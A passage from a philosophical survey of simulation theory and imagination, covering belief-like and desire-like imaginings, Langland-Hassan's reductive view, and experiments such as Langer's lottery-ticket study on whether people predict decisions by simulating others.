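The neuron recordings are more direct evidence of reuse than the scans. Many of the cells that respond when someone sees an object also respond when she imagines it, and they respond to the same features. The scans make it harder to say which mechanism people are reusing. If the default network's main function is to assemble scenes from memory, imagining a castle is an ordinary use of that network, not a reuse. Simulation theorists can answer that seeing a castle also involves these late stages, so the stages belong to the mechanism for seeing. Anderson and colleagues similarly suggest that perception may combine sensory and association areas. This reply seems fair, but it implies that people who imagine a scene often reuse only part of the mechanism they would use to see it.

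*Precision Functional Mapping of Imagined and Experienced Pain* compared real and imagined pain at eight places on the body, scanning nine people for more than seven hours each. Both activated regions that process pain. But imagined pain did not reliably reproduce the patterns specific to each place on the body, and its activity most resembled that of real pain in association areas. If Currie and Ravenscroft are right that there are pain-like imaginings, these seem to re-create pain only roughly.

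### Whether one activity can do every job

Philosophers use imagination to explain many things besides mindreading, and Kind doubts that a single mental activity can explain them all. She gives four examples. Carole is playing a board game and wants to predict her opponent's next move. Sam pictures his living room to find out whether the piano would fit where the couch is. Dennis is reading a Harry Potter novel and is overcome with sadness when a character dies. Christopher is pretending that a tree branch is a light saber.

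Much of her argument depends on the claim that supposing is a kind of imagining. Logic students can suppose that there is a round square, for instance to begin a proof that there isn't one. If that counts as imagining, Sam can't conclude that the piano would fit just because he can imagine it there. Supposing also tends to leave people unmoved. Students who suppose that their classroom is full of snakes feel no fear, though they may feel some if they then imagine the snakes. So Dennis must be doing something more than supposing that the character died.

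Christopher raises a different problem. Carole's imagined desires should not make her act as though they were her own. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that imagination guides action directly in pretend play, as belief does.

Currie and Ravenscroft's answer about Dennis is that belief-like imaginings cause feelings only in combination with suitable desire-like ones. Kind responds that the explanation then lies in the combination, not in imagination as such. She seems right, but this does little damage to simulation theory. If people can produce counterparts of many different states, we should expect the counterparts to do different jobs, as perceptions and beliefs do. Goldman says that "enactment imagination" is a technical term that need not match the ordinary idea of imagination. To explain what Carole is doing, he needs only the states that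 she uses.

### Creative imagining

In *Recreative Minds*, a review of Currie and Ravenscroft's book, Levy explains that they deliberately set aside a large part of the ordinary idea of imagination, the creative imagination with which artists and scientists make unexpected connections. They accept that someone can be creative in this sense without re-creating anything. Kind's example is the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran, who invented a way of treating amputees' phantom pain with a mirror. By his own account, there happened to be a mirror in the lab and he suggested trying it.

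The distinction is reasonable, but in *Creativity*, a chapter of his 2020 book *Explaining Imagination*, Peter Langland-Hassan writes that a philosopher who tells people imagination and creativity are different will sound as if he is dodging the question, because people expect a theory of one to shed light on the other. Mindreading may also be a poor guide to creativity. Langkau (2026) argues that creative thinking has to be free of constraints set by how the world is, whereas Carole will do best if she keeps close to what her opponent really thinks.

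Nicholas Wiltsher takes the gap as a reason to reject special imaginative states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2023 proposal treats imagination as a process that works on ordinary states such as beliefs and desires. He defines each kind of process by its norms for moving from one state to the next. In inference, for example, each step should preserve truth or follow the evidence. Imagining has other norms, which he explains by comparing imagination to a lens that can magnify, clarify or distort whatever it is pointed at. On this view, an inventor who plays with her beliefs about mirrors could be imagining without producing a counterpart of any mental state.

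This account explains invention more naturally, but it fits imagery less well. Someone who pictures an absent teacup is neither seeing one nor believing that one is there, and the neuron recordings link her state to seeing in particular. Wiltsher might reply that images are just more material for the process to work on. In that case, the two theories are easier to combine than he suggests. A composer who tries out a new symphony in her head may be re-creating the experience of hearing music, even though nobody has heard that music before. Currie and Ravenscroft can say what kind of state she is in at each moment, but not why she decides to bring in a clarinet. A theory of the process would help explain that decision.

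### Imagery without imagination

Bence Nanay, also writing in 2023, would remove imagination from the scientific study of the mind. He thinks the word "imagination" doesn't pick out a single kind of thing in the mind or brain, just as everyday words such as "lily" often don't match the categories biologists use. He thinks researchers would often do better to talk about mental imagery, because it is already a useful category in cognitive science.

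The 2026 studies suit this proposal because the researchers set out to study imagery. But an image often doesn't settle what someone is imagining. A person can use the same mental picture of a suitcase in her living room to imagine the suitcase on its own or with a cat hidden behind it. A mental picture of a beer is also different from an imagined decision to go into Central Café. Simulation theorists who adopted Nanay's proposal would need another name for imagined decisions, and would still have to show that such states exist, which the evidence about vision can't establish.

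### Arcangeli's version

Margherita Arcangeli defends re-creation as a general theory of imagination without tying it to shared mechanisms. In *Imagination Between Bats and Cats*, she describes a family of imaginative states, each of which re-creates part of what an ordinary state does in the mind or part of what it is like to be in that state. Sensory imagination re-creates perception, and cognitive imagination re-creates belief. She has also argued that supposition is a third variety. This would help with Kind's examples, because we would have no reason to expect supposing to arouse feelings or show what is possible just because other kinds of imagining do.

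Langland-Hassan, replying to Arcangeli, asks how we can tell which state an imagining re-creates. Someone who remembers a friend's birthday party seems to re-create seeing it, but the memory is also like a belief, because the person takes the party to have happened and can reason from it. Arcangeli answers that real episodes are usually mixtures whose parts theorists have to separate. Remembering the party may involve both perception-like and belief-like imaginings, though she adds that memory brings complications of its own.

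He also asks what all re-creative imaginings have in common. Their likeness to other states isn't enough, because likeness is symmetric, as it was between Lisa's experience of a banana and Sam's image of one. Currie and Ravenscroft can solve this problem by appealing to reuse, but Arcangeli can't, because her view doesn't depend on shared mechanisms. She suggests that imaginings have a distinctive feel and some core features of their own, but grants that these still need a satisfying account.

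Langland-Hassan resists her view mainly because he thinks ordinary states are enough. He holds, for example, that believing it merely possible that the moon is made of blue cheese is already a way of imagining that it is. Arcangeli objects that this may explain how we attribute imaginings to other people, but leaves out what imagining is like for the person doing it. They disagree less about imagery, since Langland-Hassan accepts that people use mental images. But the chess player may picture nothing when she works out her opponent's move, and if her ordinary beliefs about what he thinks and wants are enough to explain her prediction, she does not need imaginative counterparts.

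## Imagined beliefs and imagined desires

To simulate her opponent's decision, the chess player needs stand-ins for his beliefs about the board and his wish to win. Most philosophers of imagination accept that people can produce stand-ins for beliefs, but stand-ins for desires are much more controversial. At least one philosopher thinks people manage without either kind.

### Belief-like imaginings

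A belief-like imagining can have the same content as a belief, and it leads to similar conclusions. *Desire-Like Imagination* (Kind 2016) describes Huali, a young gymnast who dreams of the 2020 Olympics. If Huali believes that she will compete, and knows that the Games will be in Tokyo, she will conclude that she is going to Tokyo. If she only imagines competing, she will tend to use the same real belief about the location and imagine being in Tokyo.

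Even two-year-olds can reason from what they imagine. Alan Leslie held a pretend tea party at which children "filled" two toy cups with imaginary juice or tea. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back. When he asked which cup was empty, the children pointed to the one he had turned over, although both had been empty all along.

Children at such a party don't expect the table to be wet. Tamar Gendler uses "quarantine" for this tendency to confine the effects of imagined events to the imagined episode. Quarantine isn't perfect, since someone who has imagined a monster in the closet may hesitate to open the door. But people usually find it easy to keep what they imagine separate from what they believe. Sinhababu, in *Imagination and Belief*, points out that he can imagine being Spider-Man while believing that he isn't, though he would find it hard to believe both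 that he is Spider-Man and that he isn't, or to imagine both. He also doesn't try to shoot webs, as he might if he believed he were Spider-Man.

### Nichols and Stich's boxes

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich explain how imagining is like believing, and how the two stay separate, with a diagram of the mind in which each box stands for a type of mental state. To believe that a cup is empty is to have a representation with that content in the Belief Box. They add a Possible World Box, which holds whatever a person is imagining or pretending.

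Their central proposal, now known as the single code hypothesis, is that the representations in the two boxes have the same format. The mechanisms that draw conclusions from beliefs can therefore also work on imagined premises, and so can the "UpDater", which revises a person's beliefs when something changes. When the experimenter tips the cup, the UpDater revises what the child imagines about the party just as it would revise her beliefs about real juice.

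Inference can't explain everything people make up. Nichols and Stich asked college students to act out scenes, including a meal in a fancy restaurant. When one diner asked for a sharper knife for his lamb chops, the waiter came back with an imaginary two-handed Japanese sword, chopped some peppercorns with it and accidentally cut off a woman's head. None of this follows from the premise that they are in a restaurant, so Nichols and Stich posit a "Script Elaborator" that fills in the details, though they say little about how it works.

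In Nichols and Stich's diagram, the Possible World Box has no direct connection to decision-making. The student playing the waiter has a real desire to behave as he would if the story were true, and real beliefs about what would or might happen in that case. Neil Van Leeuwen objects in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is* (2011). He once watched two improvisers who were acting out a duel mount imaginary pterodactyls and start jousting. Neither can have believed that if he were in a duel he would mount a pterodactyl. Nichols and Stich could reply that the actors believed only that they might, but that makes it harder to explain why they did this and not something else.

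Currie and Ravenscroft also accept belief-like imaginings. They differ from Nichols and Stich mainly in adding desire-like ones, which they describe as another product of the same capacity for re-creating mental states. Nichols and Stich think their own account borrows from both sides of the debate about simulation and belongs to neither, but they concede a good deal to simulation theorists. If people reason from imagined premises with the same mechanism they use to reason from their beliefs, then their reasoning, at least, seems to involve the reuse that the definition of simulation requires.

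### Why simulation theorists want imagined desires

Imagining someone's beliefs is often not enough to predict their decision. Kind's example is Stefanie, who is playing the board game Settlers of Catan and wants to know where her opponent will build. One spot will bring him wheat and ore, the other wood and brick. She can imagine believing what he believes about both spots and still not know which he will choose, because that depends on what he wants. She can't just consult her own desire for wood and brick, since he is in a different position. Roelofs (2021), in *Longings in Limbo*, adds that a chess player who takes up her opponent's perspective has to re-create his desire that she lose, which she doesn't share.

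Currie and Ravenscroft would say she has a desire-like imagining. Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan call the same state an "i-desire", and Goldman calls it a "make-desire". Its role in reasoning is supposed to resemble that of a desire. Someone who imaginatively wants something tends to imaginatively want the means to it, just as with a real desire.

A desire-like imagining is different from imagining *that* one has a desire, which is a belief-like imagining about a desire. This matters for simulation theory because if Stefanie only imagines that she wants wheat, she still has to work out what a person who wants wheat would do, and she might need a theory for that.

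The best-known arguments for desire-like imaginings are about pretence and fiction. In *Wanting Things You Don't Want* (2007), Doggett and Egan claim that we need such imaginings to explain both. Someone pretending to be a bank robber points her finger like a gun and announces a robbery, although she doesn't believe she is a robber. Doggett and Egan think her belief-like and desire-like imaginings together move her to act, much as beliefs and desires move a real robber.

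The argument from fiction starts from the idea that emotions usually depend on a desire as well as a belief. Viewers of *The Sopranos* feel anxious when the gangster Tony Soprano is trying to escape the police, though many of them would want a real gangster caught. People who watch *Romeo and Juliet* are upset when the lovers die but don't want anyone to rewrite the play. Currie and Ravenscroft, and Doggett and Egan, can say that the audience wants the play to stay as it is and imaginatively wants the lovers to live. These attitudes don't conflict, just as imagining that one is Spider-Man doesn't conflict with believing that one isn't.

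Currie later supported this with an invented television drama in which an assassin pursues Margaret Thatcher. As he watches, Currie finds himself on the assassin's side. If he really wanted Thatcher to die, her death ought to satisfy him, but he would be appalled if she ran into the room where he was watching and someone murdered her there. He concludes that what he has is not really a desire.

*A (new) argument for i-desires* (2026), a conference abstract, considers people who reread a novel. On the first reading they fear a disaster, then learn in the last chapter that there was never any danger. On the second reading they often feel the same fear, although they know that the disaster doesn't happen. Ordinary desires work differently, since a patient who wants to avoid surgery stops being anxious once she learns that she doesn't need it. The abstract concludes that the reader has a desire-like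 imagining, which no fact about the real world could satisfy.

### Explanations that use ordinary desires

Kind had already rejected desire-like imaginings as unnecessary in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Desire* (2011), and Spaulding agrees with her. They think the viewer simply wants Tony to escape. It isn't strange to want this and also want gangsters caught, since people have conflicting desires all the time. Kind's examples include wanting both to work on Saturday and to spend the whole day with one's children.

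Funkhouser and Spaulding (2009) explain pretence in a similar way. They hold that an imagining leads to action only indirectly, in combination with ordinary states such as a desire to pretend. This fits what people do in games. A child playing a terrible biting monster only mimes biting. If she really wanted to bite her family, or had an imagined desire that worked in the same way, it would be puzzling that she doesn't bite them. A desire to pretend to bite explains why she only mimes it.

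Currie's example is harder for Kind and Spaulding, but Langland-Hassan (2020), in *Consuming Fictions Part II*, offers another answer, suggesting that Currie has an ordinary desire that Thatcher die *in the play*. Her real death would not satisfy that desire, so there is no need for a new type of state. Langland-Hassan adds that defenders of desire-like imaginings also have to mention the work, because characters in different stories can have the same name.

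This is a good answer to Currie, but it explains the rereader's fear less well. The rereader wants the disaster not to happen in the novel and knows that it doesn't. Langland-Hassan could say that she isn't thinking about the ending while she is absorbed in chapter three. That seems possible, and Roelofs points out that attention affects how strongly ordinary desires influence people's feelings. For example, a student who wants above all to finish her PhD may feel only regret when she hears her friends playing games next door.

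Another objection is that desire-like imaginings would need incompatible properties. Kind observes that they must be able to cause action if they are to explain pretence, but must not cause action if they are to explain our responses to fiction, since nobody tries to help Tony escape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nichols sees a similar tension between Currie and Ravenscroft's explanations of why fiction moves us and why we have mixed reactions to tragedy and horror.

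In mindreading, imagined desires have a different role. The chess player's imagined desire has to affect her imagined decision without moving her hand, and it need not make her feel anything. Roelofs notes that when the player spots a winning move for her opponent, she may imagine being pleased but actually feels dismay. Simulation theorists could therefore give up the argument from pretence, and perhaps the one from fiction as well. That would remove the conflict, but it would leave them with less independent evidence that desire-like imaginings exist.

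### Desires in limbo

If people have both desires and desire-like imaginings, it is odd that they can't easily tell them apart. Kind points out that we seldom confuse imagining something with believing it, but viewers of *The Sopranos* would normally just say they want Tony to get away. She adds that we hold people accountable for what they want in fiction, which makes little sense if they don't really want it.

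Roelofs answers that the real state and the imagined one differ less for desire than for belief. Imagining frees a state from the rules that normally govern it. Beliefs have to fit the evidence, so being free of that rule makes an imagined belief very different from a real one. But a person can want something for no particular reason. Desires also need beliefs to have effects, and nobody has beliefs about how to help Tony, so a real desire for his escape and an imagined one would have much the same effects.

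Roelofs suggests finding out which of the two a viewer has by asking what she would want if she learned that the series was a documentary. Many viewers would clearly turn against Tony, so they only imaginatively want him to escape. Others would still be on his side, so they really want him to escape. For a third group there is no definite answer, and Roelofs describes their states as "in limbo" between the two. This group may be a minority for crime dramas, but Roelofs expects such states to be more common with fantastical stories. It is hard to say whom a viewer would support if a war between Mars and the Asteroid Belt were real, because so much else about her life would have to be different. If many cases are unclear, that would explain why the distinction is unfamiliar and why people disagree about whether to judge each other for such feelings.

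The reply works better for mindreading than for fiction. Roelofs imagines someone who tries to predict a serial killer's movements by imaginatively wanting to murder people. She can tell that she doesn't really want to murder anyone, because she knows how she could act on the desire and has no inclination to. The chess player can tell for the same reason.

### Hoping and regretting

Blumberg and Strohminger (2025), in *Imaginative Hopes and Other Desires*, test whether the analogy between desire and its imaginative counterpart holds for other attitudes that involve desire. Some of these, such as hope and regret, depend on what a person believes. It sounds wrong to say that Ann believes Bill lost the race but hopes that he won, or that she regrets that he won but doesn't believe he did.

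If there are imaginative desires, Blumberg and Strohminger argue, there should also be imaginative hopes. A viewer who imaginatively wants Tony to escape would surely also say that she hopes he will. And if imaginative desire stands to imagination as desire stands to belief, two things should follow:

- What a person really believes should not limit what she can imaginatively hope.
- What she imagines should limit it, in the way that beliefs limit ordinary hopes.

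Neither seems to be true. Even when Bill is watching the play, it still sounds wrong to say that he believes Juliet died but hopes that she survived. And it sounds fine to say that a viewer hopes Tony will get away and imagines that he does. Regret raises the same problem, because it sounds wrong to say that Bill regrets Juliet's death but doesn't believe that she died.

Defenders of desire-like imaginings could reply that "Bill believes that Juliet died" may report what he takes to happen in the play, in which case the sentence doesn't set an imaginative hope against a real belief. They could also say that a viewer who imagines Tony getting away may be daydreaming about how the episode could end rather than imagining the events on the screen. Roelofs holds that imagined states affect each other in the usual way only when they belong to the same imaginative project.

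The expected limits also look more plausible in mindreading. Someone simulating a friend who hopes it won't rain could hardly give the simulated friend the belief that it is already pouring. So Blumberg and Strohminger have shown that the analogy needs to be stated more carefully, but perhaps not that simulation theorists should abandon it.

### Langland-Hassan's reduction

Langland-Hassan (2020), in *Explaining Imagination*, goes further than Kind or Spaulding and tries to do without belief-like imaginings as well. He thinks attitude imagining is just the use of ordinary states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. He compares an explanation of imagination to a recipe, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A recipe for cake can't include cake as an ingredient, and Langland-Hassan thinks philosophers make that mistake when they explain imagination with special imaginative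 states.

In *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining*, Chasid (2025) illustrates the proposal with Mary, who is reading a novel in which Bernie Sanders is the US president. On this view, her imagining that he is president is a judgement that he is president in the novel. In other contexts, it might be a desire that he become president or a judgement that he could have been. The ordinary state need not have the same content as the imagining. Children who imagine that a lump of mud is a pie believe that it is a pie *in the game*, which explains why they don't eat it.

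Van Leeuwen objected that people often have to keep a possibility in mind for some time before they reach a judgement about it. In *Replies to Hill, Kim, Tuna, and Van Leeuwen*, Langland-Hassan responds that they can do this by asking themselves a question. To find out whether he can hold a footrace beside the local pool, he asks himself whether the rules allow it and remembers a sign that forbids running. He doesn't need to imagine the race. On this account, the chess player could ask herself what her opponent will do if he sees the undefended knight, and answer from her beliefs about him and about chess.

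Chasid's first objection is about spontaneous imaginings. Someone might suddenly imagine that two dice are chatting, or that a week in Fiji lasts only five days. If these were judgements, she would need some reason for them, and she could be mistaken. Langland-Hassan could say that she judges these things to be merely possible. But children who imagine a flying pig may tell an experimenter that flying pigs are impossible. A judgement about a bare possibility also would not explain her feelings. She may cheer up if she imagines that gazing at three new moons in a row prevents cancer, but merely judging that this is logically possible would not cheer anyone up.

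Chasid's second objection is about rewatching films. In *The Sixth Sense*, a psychologist who seems to be alive turns out to be a ghost. Viewers who know this can rewatch the film and easily imagine that he is alive, although they believe that he is dead in the film. Langland-Hassan might reply that they judge only that the film presents him as alive at this stage. Chasid thinks this judgement could not explain why they are moved.

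These objections, especially the one about unbidden imaginings, make it doubtful that all imagining is ordinary belief and desire. But they are weaker evidence that mindreading requires more than these. The chess player's imagining is deliberate and has a clear purpose, and Chasid allows that Langland-Hassan's strategy seems to work for guided imaginings. People could have a special attitude for daydreams and films but predict each other's decisions without it.

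In *Without pretense*, Tooming (2015) argues against Goldman's use of pretend attitudes in mindreading. He doubts that Goldman needs pretend beliefs to explain the relevant experiments, and that pretend desires are a different kind of state from real ones. Yet Goldman can't drop either, because in his main model people predict behaviour by feeding pretend beliefs and desires into their own minds. Tooming concludes that this model may be incoherent, although Goldman has another model of mindreading in which simulation plays a much smaller part.

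Roelofs's examples help answer the point about desires, since the chess player can clearly distinguish her own wish to win from the opposite wish she briefly adopts. The case for pretend beliefs is weaker. If she can predict her opponent's move by asking herself questions and drawing on her ordinary beliefs, her correct prediction is no evidence that she has pretended to believe anything.

### Which versions of simulation theory survive

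If people had belief-like imaginings but no desire-like ones, they could still simulate each other's reasoning. Vincent could work out what Yvonne believes by reasoning from her premises, as before. But he would have more trouble predicting her trip to the zoo. Without a pretend desire, he would have to keep in mind that Yvonne *wants* to go, which looks like the psychological knowledge that Robins said Vincent would need.

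Simulation would still help to predict some decisions. Gordon can rely on his own wish to avoid an intruder, because almost everyone shares it. When the target's goal is different, a predictor can often work out how to achieve it without wanting it, as a travel agent plans a client's journey without wanting to go anywhere. Likewise, the chess player can look for her opponent's best move. This works well if the opponent has one clear aim. If he also wants to get home for dinner, she has to judge how much each aim matters to him and which he will act on. She can do that only with imagined desires of about the right strength or some knowledge of how people choose.

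If there are no special imaginative states, the accounts of high-level simulation given by Goldman and by Currie and Ravenscroft depend on states that don't exist. The chess player would have only ordinary beliefs about her opponent and the game, none of them simulated. Mirroring could still occur, since it doesn't involve imagined beliefs or desires. The claim that visual images re-create seeing could also still be true, because Langland-Hassan doesn't deny that people have mental images.

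Heal's view is the least threatened, because she claims that the player has to think about the board herself, which the player can do with ordinary beliefs about chess. But a theory theorist could accept this and still insist that the player needs a theory to work out from the best move which move her opponent will actually make.

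## Predicting a decision by running one's own reasoning

If people can take on someone else's beliefs and desires in imagination, they still have to get from these to a prediction. Simulation theorists think they do so by running their own minds off-line. Stich and Nichols turned this idea into a diagram in order to criticise it, and Goldman liked the diagram enough to reprint it. With a later revision, it has four steps:

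1. The predictor imagines having the target's beliefs and desires. Each desire needs roughly the right strength as well as the right content.
2. Her inference mechanism draws further conclusions from the imagined beliefs, and her decision-making mechanism reaches a decision, just as it would with real beliefs and desires.
3. Something stops this decision from reaching the systems that control her movements.
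4. She forms an ordinary belief that the target will decide the same way.

All of this may happen unconsciously, in which case the prediction simply occurs to her. How she finds out what the target believes and wants is a separate problem, but we can assume for now that she knows.

Goldman thinks people hold back decisions in this way whenever they plan for something that may not happen. Suppose some friends can't agree on a restaurant, and the one who is driving works out how he would get to restaurant A. In Goldman's view, he pretends to have the goal of going there and runs his decision-making off-line. Stich and Nichols reply that he may just be asking which route is best, as an engineer asks how best to build a bridge at a given spot, which takes no pretence. They seem right about the driver, since he can plan a route without wanting to take it, as a travel agent does. So the evidence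 that people run decisions on pretend desires has to come from how they predict decisions.

### Predicting a belief and a feeling

The process is easiest to follow when the target only has to draw a conclusion. In an example from Stich and Nichols, Sven believes all Italians like pasta. He meets Maria and learns she is Italian. What will he say if someone asks whether Maria likes pasta?

Suppose Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and that Maria is Italian. If asked whether Maria likes pasta, he will obviously say yes. Someone who predicts this by simulation feeds Sven's two beliefs into her own inference mechanism as pretend beliefs, and it produces the conclusion that Maria likes pasta. She can't add this conclusion to her own beliefs as it stands, since she may know several Italians who don't care for pasta. She first has to put "Sven believes that" in front of it. A theory theorist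 would say instead that she derives Sven's answer from a tacit theory of how people reason.

Stich and Nichols are much less hostile to simulation here than elsewhere. They think people may well predict each other's inferences this way, though they don't commit to a view. Even if people do, someone could simulate Sven's conclusion about Maria but use a theory to work out whether he will cook pasta for her.

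A simulation can also end in a feeling. Kahneman and Tversky's *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981) describes two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic, and arrive half an hour after their flights were both due to leave. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time. Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Stich and Nichols report that 96% of people asked said Mr Tees would be more upset.

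Goldman cited this result in support of simulation. People can imagine hearing each piece of news, notice that the near miss feels worse, and attribute that feeling to Mr Tees. Or they might just know that near misses hurt more, so we can't tell from the 96% which method they used.

Both sides assumed that the 96% were right, but later research gives some reason for doubt. *Looking forward to looking backward*, a 2004 paper by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, describes studies in which subway riders overestimated how much more regret they would feel after nearly catching a train than after clearly missing it. Students made the same mistake about nearly winning a contest. Regret isn't the same as being upset, and Mr Tees may still be a little more upset than Mr Crane. But if people predict these feelings by imagining them, they seem to imagine too large a difference.

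### Thinking about the same things

On Heal's view, the predictor in the Sven case spends most of her time thinking about Italians and pasta, as Sven does, and very little thinking about his mind. Heal's account of the case would not mention off-line mechanisms.

Heal supports this view by comparing thought about other people with thought about possibilities. Suppose that learning the bridge is closed would lead someone to conclude that she'll be late. Wondering "what if the bridge is closed?" should then lead her to conclude that she would be late in that case. She uses the same ability to think about bridges and delays both times, and it would make no sense to credit her with separate theories of what is the case and what might be. Heal thinks that we extend this ability again when we ask what another person will conclude from the same news.

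She also doubts that anyone has the theory that theory theorists need. Examples like Sven's are artificially simple. Suppose Sven also hears that Maria lives in Turin, has two brothers and can't eat wheat. The predictor sees at once which of these facts might make him reconsider, but nobody has written down general rules for deciding what is relevant to what. This is part of what philosophers call the frame problem. A theory theorist has to suppose that people solved it tacitly as small children, while Heal only has to suppose that they can do the thinking themselves. I think this is a good argument that we simulate other people's inferences, though it doesn't rule out our using a theory to predict what someone will do with the conclusion.

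Heal explains the method's success by saying that people's thoughts tend to follow real connections between things. Nichols and Stich correct this with an example. Pam, a New Age believer, can easily predict the religious beliefs of Sam, who shares her religion, even though the religion is false. She succeeds because they both take the same things to be connected, whether or not those things really are. This correction improves Heal's account without undermining it.

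Her account also implies a limit. A simulator who thinks about the same subject matter as the target can follow his reasoning about it, but she has no reason to follow him if something else changes his mind, such as which end of a table an object is on. In *Simulation and Cognitive Penetrability* (2003, first published in 1996), Heal therefore says that we should mainly expect simulation to cope with rational connections between the contents of thoughts. The connections she has in mind need not be strictly logical. People decide things in a hurry and rely on short cuts and habits, and a simulator can follow them as long as she can see some sense in the step.

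### The argument from surprising behaviour

Heal proposed the restriction partly in answer to an experimental argument. A model in a wind tunnel will reveal a tendency in planes of its shape even if nobody has noticed it before. Stich and Nichols argued in 1992 that off-line simulation should have the same advantage. If human decision-making has an unknown quirk, people who predict decisions by running their own decision-making should reproduce the quirk and predict correctly. People who rely on a theory should predict wrongly, because the theory leaves the quirk out.

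Stich and Nichols call a prediction "cognitively penetrable" if it depends on what the predictor knows or doesn't know about psychology. They thought theory-based predictions would be penetrable and simulated ones would not. To find out which kind people make, they searched the psychological literature for surprising behaviour.

One of Stich and Nichols's examples was the position effect. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, passers-by compared four identical pairs of pantyhose and chose the best. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani report in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* that the pairs attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, from left to right. When Nisbett and Wilson asked whether position had made any difference, virtually everyone said no. Stich and Nichols think that most people can easily imagine being in this situation, but that few would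 predict the result.

In another example, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office a few days before the Super Bowl. She let some buyers choose a ticket and handed one to the others. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had chosen their tickets asked for $8.67 on average, while those who had been handed one asked for $1.96. When Stich described the experiment to his students and asked them to predict the outcome, they expected no significant difference.

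Harris and Goldman objected that the students had the wrong inputs. Each of Langer's buyers knew about only one way of getting a ticket and had owned the ticket for days. The students heard about both ways and had a minute or two to think. Stich and Nichols agreed that the criticism was fair.

Harris made a similar point about a third example, belief perseverance. In experiments on this, people took a test that seemed to show they were good at something, such as telling real suicide notes from fake ones. They kept believing it even after the researchers told them the results were bogus. Harris said that students asked to predict this outcome never get the chance to believe the false results if they hear the whole story at once. Stich and Nichols then told a handful of students the story in two parts, with a gap between them, and most still predicted wrongly.

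In a 1973 study, Günter Bierbrauer re-enacted Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. His observers watched someone give what seemed to be the strongest possible electric shock to another person, and some played the part themselves, but they still greatly underestimated how many people would obey. This is awkward for simulation theorists, though someone acting a part may not feel the pressure that Milgram's participants felt.

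### Watching someone sell a lottery ticket

In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (1996), Nichols, Stich and colleagues tried to give predictors the best possible inputs. They first ran their own version of Langer's study, without the delay. Thirty people came to judge whether fifteen sentences were grammatical, and each got a ticket for a $30 lottery as a reward. The experimenter gave half of them a ticket and let the other half pick one of three. About five minutes later, after the grammar task, he said he might need to buy some tickets back and asked them to name a price.

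The researchers then filmed an actor going through the same procedure. They made two tapes, which differed only in the first two minutes, when he either received a ticket or chose one. A group of 39 observers watched him receive the ticket, and another 38 watched him choose. Both groups predicted his answers to the grammar questions and the price he would ask. The table gives the average prices.

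| | Ticket handed over | Ticket chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Price that participants asked | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Price that observers predicted | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| The same, leaving out predictions above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

The participants who had chosen their tickets asked for almost four times as much as those who had not. The observers' predictions for the two tapes did not differ significantly, with or without the very high predictions. The observers did much better on the grammar questions, where they were right 84% of the time.

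Nichols and colleagues argue that the observers met both conditions for a successful simulation. They came from the same population as the participants, so their decision-making should have been similar. They also saw everything on tape, and everyone the researchers interviewed afterwards remembered whether the man had chosen his ticket, so they should have had the right pretend beliefs and desires.

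This study is better evidence than Stich's classroom surveys, but it was small. When the researchers left out the highest predictions, the observers did expect a chooser to ask for about a third more. A larger study might have found that the observers predicted the direction of the difference correctly but underestimated its size.

In another experiment, the predictor and the target are the same person, so there is no doubt that they are alike. *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and Leslie, 1995) describes a study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Students examined a mug with their university's logo. About half of them then imagined owning it and predicted the lowest price at which they would give it up. Soon afterwards, everyone received a mug and the chance to exchange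 it for money.

In one group, the students predicted they would ask an average of $3.73 for the mug, and then asked for $5.40. Students who had made no prediction asked for $6.46, so predicting a low price may have lowered what the first group asked for. Poor inputs are an unlikely explanation, since it is very easy to imagine owning a mug one has just been looking at. I think this is the most troublesome result for simulation theorists, because it doesn't depend on comparing strangers or on a rare situation.

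### Trying to reproduce the effects

Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues questioned whether the Langer effect was reliable enough to test anything. In *Choice or No Choice* (1995), they report four experiments that consistently failed to reproduce it under the conditions Nichols and Stich's group had used. They conclude that the effect depends on some unknown combination of factors. If so, researchers can't be sure they showed those factors to the observers.

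Nichols and colleagues answer that this doesn't matter. Their own participants did show the effect, and the tape included everything that might have caused it, so a simulator should have predicted it whatever the cause. They add that Kühberger's participants were presumably Austrian while theirs and Langer's were American, and that Americans are more inclined to hold individuals responsible for outcomes.

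The answer works only if choosing a ticket really raised the price in their experiment. With fifteen people in each group, a few unusually high prices could have produced much of the difference by chance, and simulating the man on the tape would not help anyone predict a chance result. The original difference was statistically significant, but the four later failures make this possibility harder to dismiss.

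Kühberger's group also suggested that seeing the man might have led observers to rely on his behaviour instead of simulating him. Nichols and colleagues reply that people can usually see those whose behaviour they predict, so simulation would play little part in ordinary life. That conclusion is too strong, since people might use both methods. But anyone who relied on the man's behaviour would have had little reason to predict different prices, because the tapes were identical after the first two minutes.

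The position effect has turned out to be just as delicate. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found it only when they arranged the objects in a particular way. People also predicted it correctly when they had enough help imagining the situation. Other researchers have found that people prefer the middle of a row.

Nakajima and colleagues think the hand people reach with may be part of the explanation. In one of their earlier experiments, they put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, who then picked up goods with the other hand. People using their right hands took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and people using their left hands took 63% from the leftmost. If reaching matters this much, someone who imagines only comparing the pantyhose leaves out an important part of the situation.

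The 2006 result is what Harris and Goldman would have hoped for, and Kuehberger's group thinks it strengthens the case for simulation. It does weaken one of the original objections. But a fuller description of the situation would also give more information to someone reasoning from a theory of how minds work, so a correct prediction doesn't show that people simulated.

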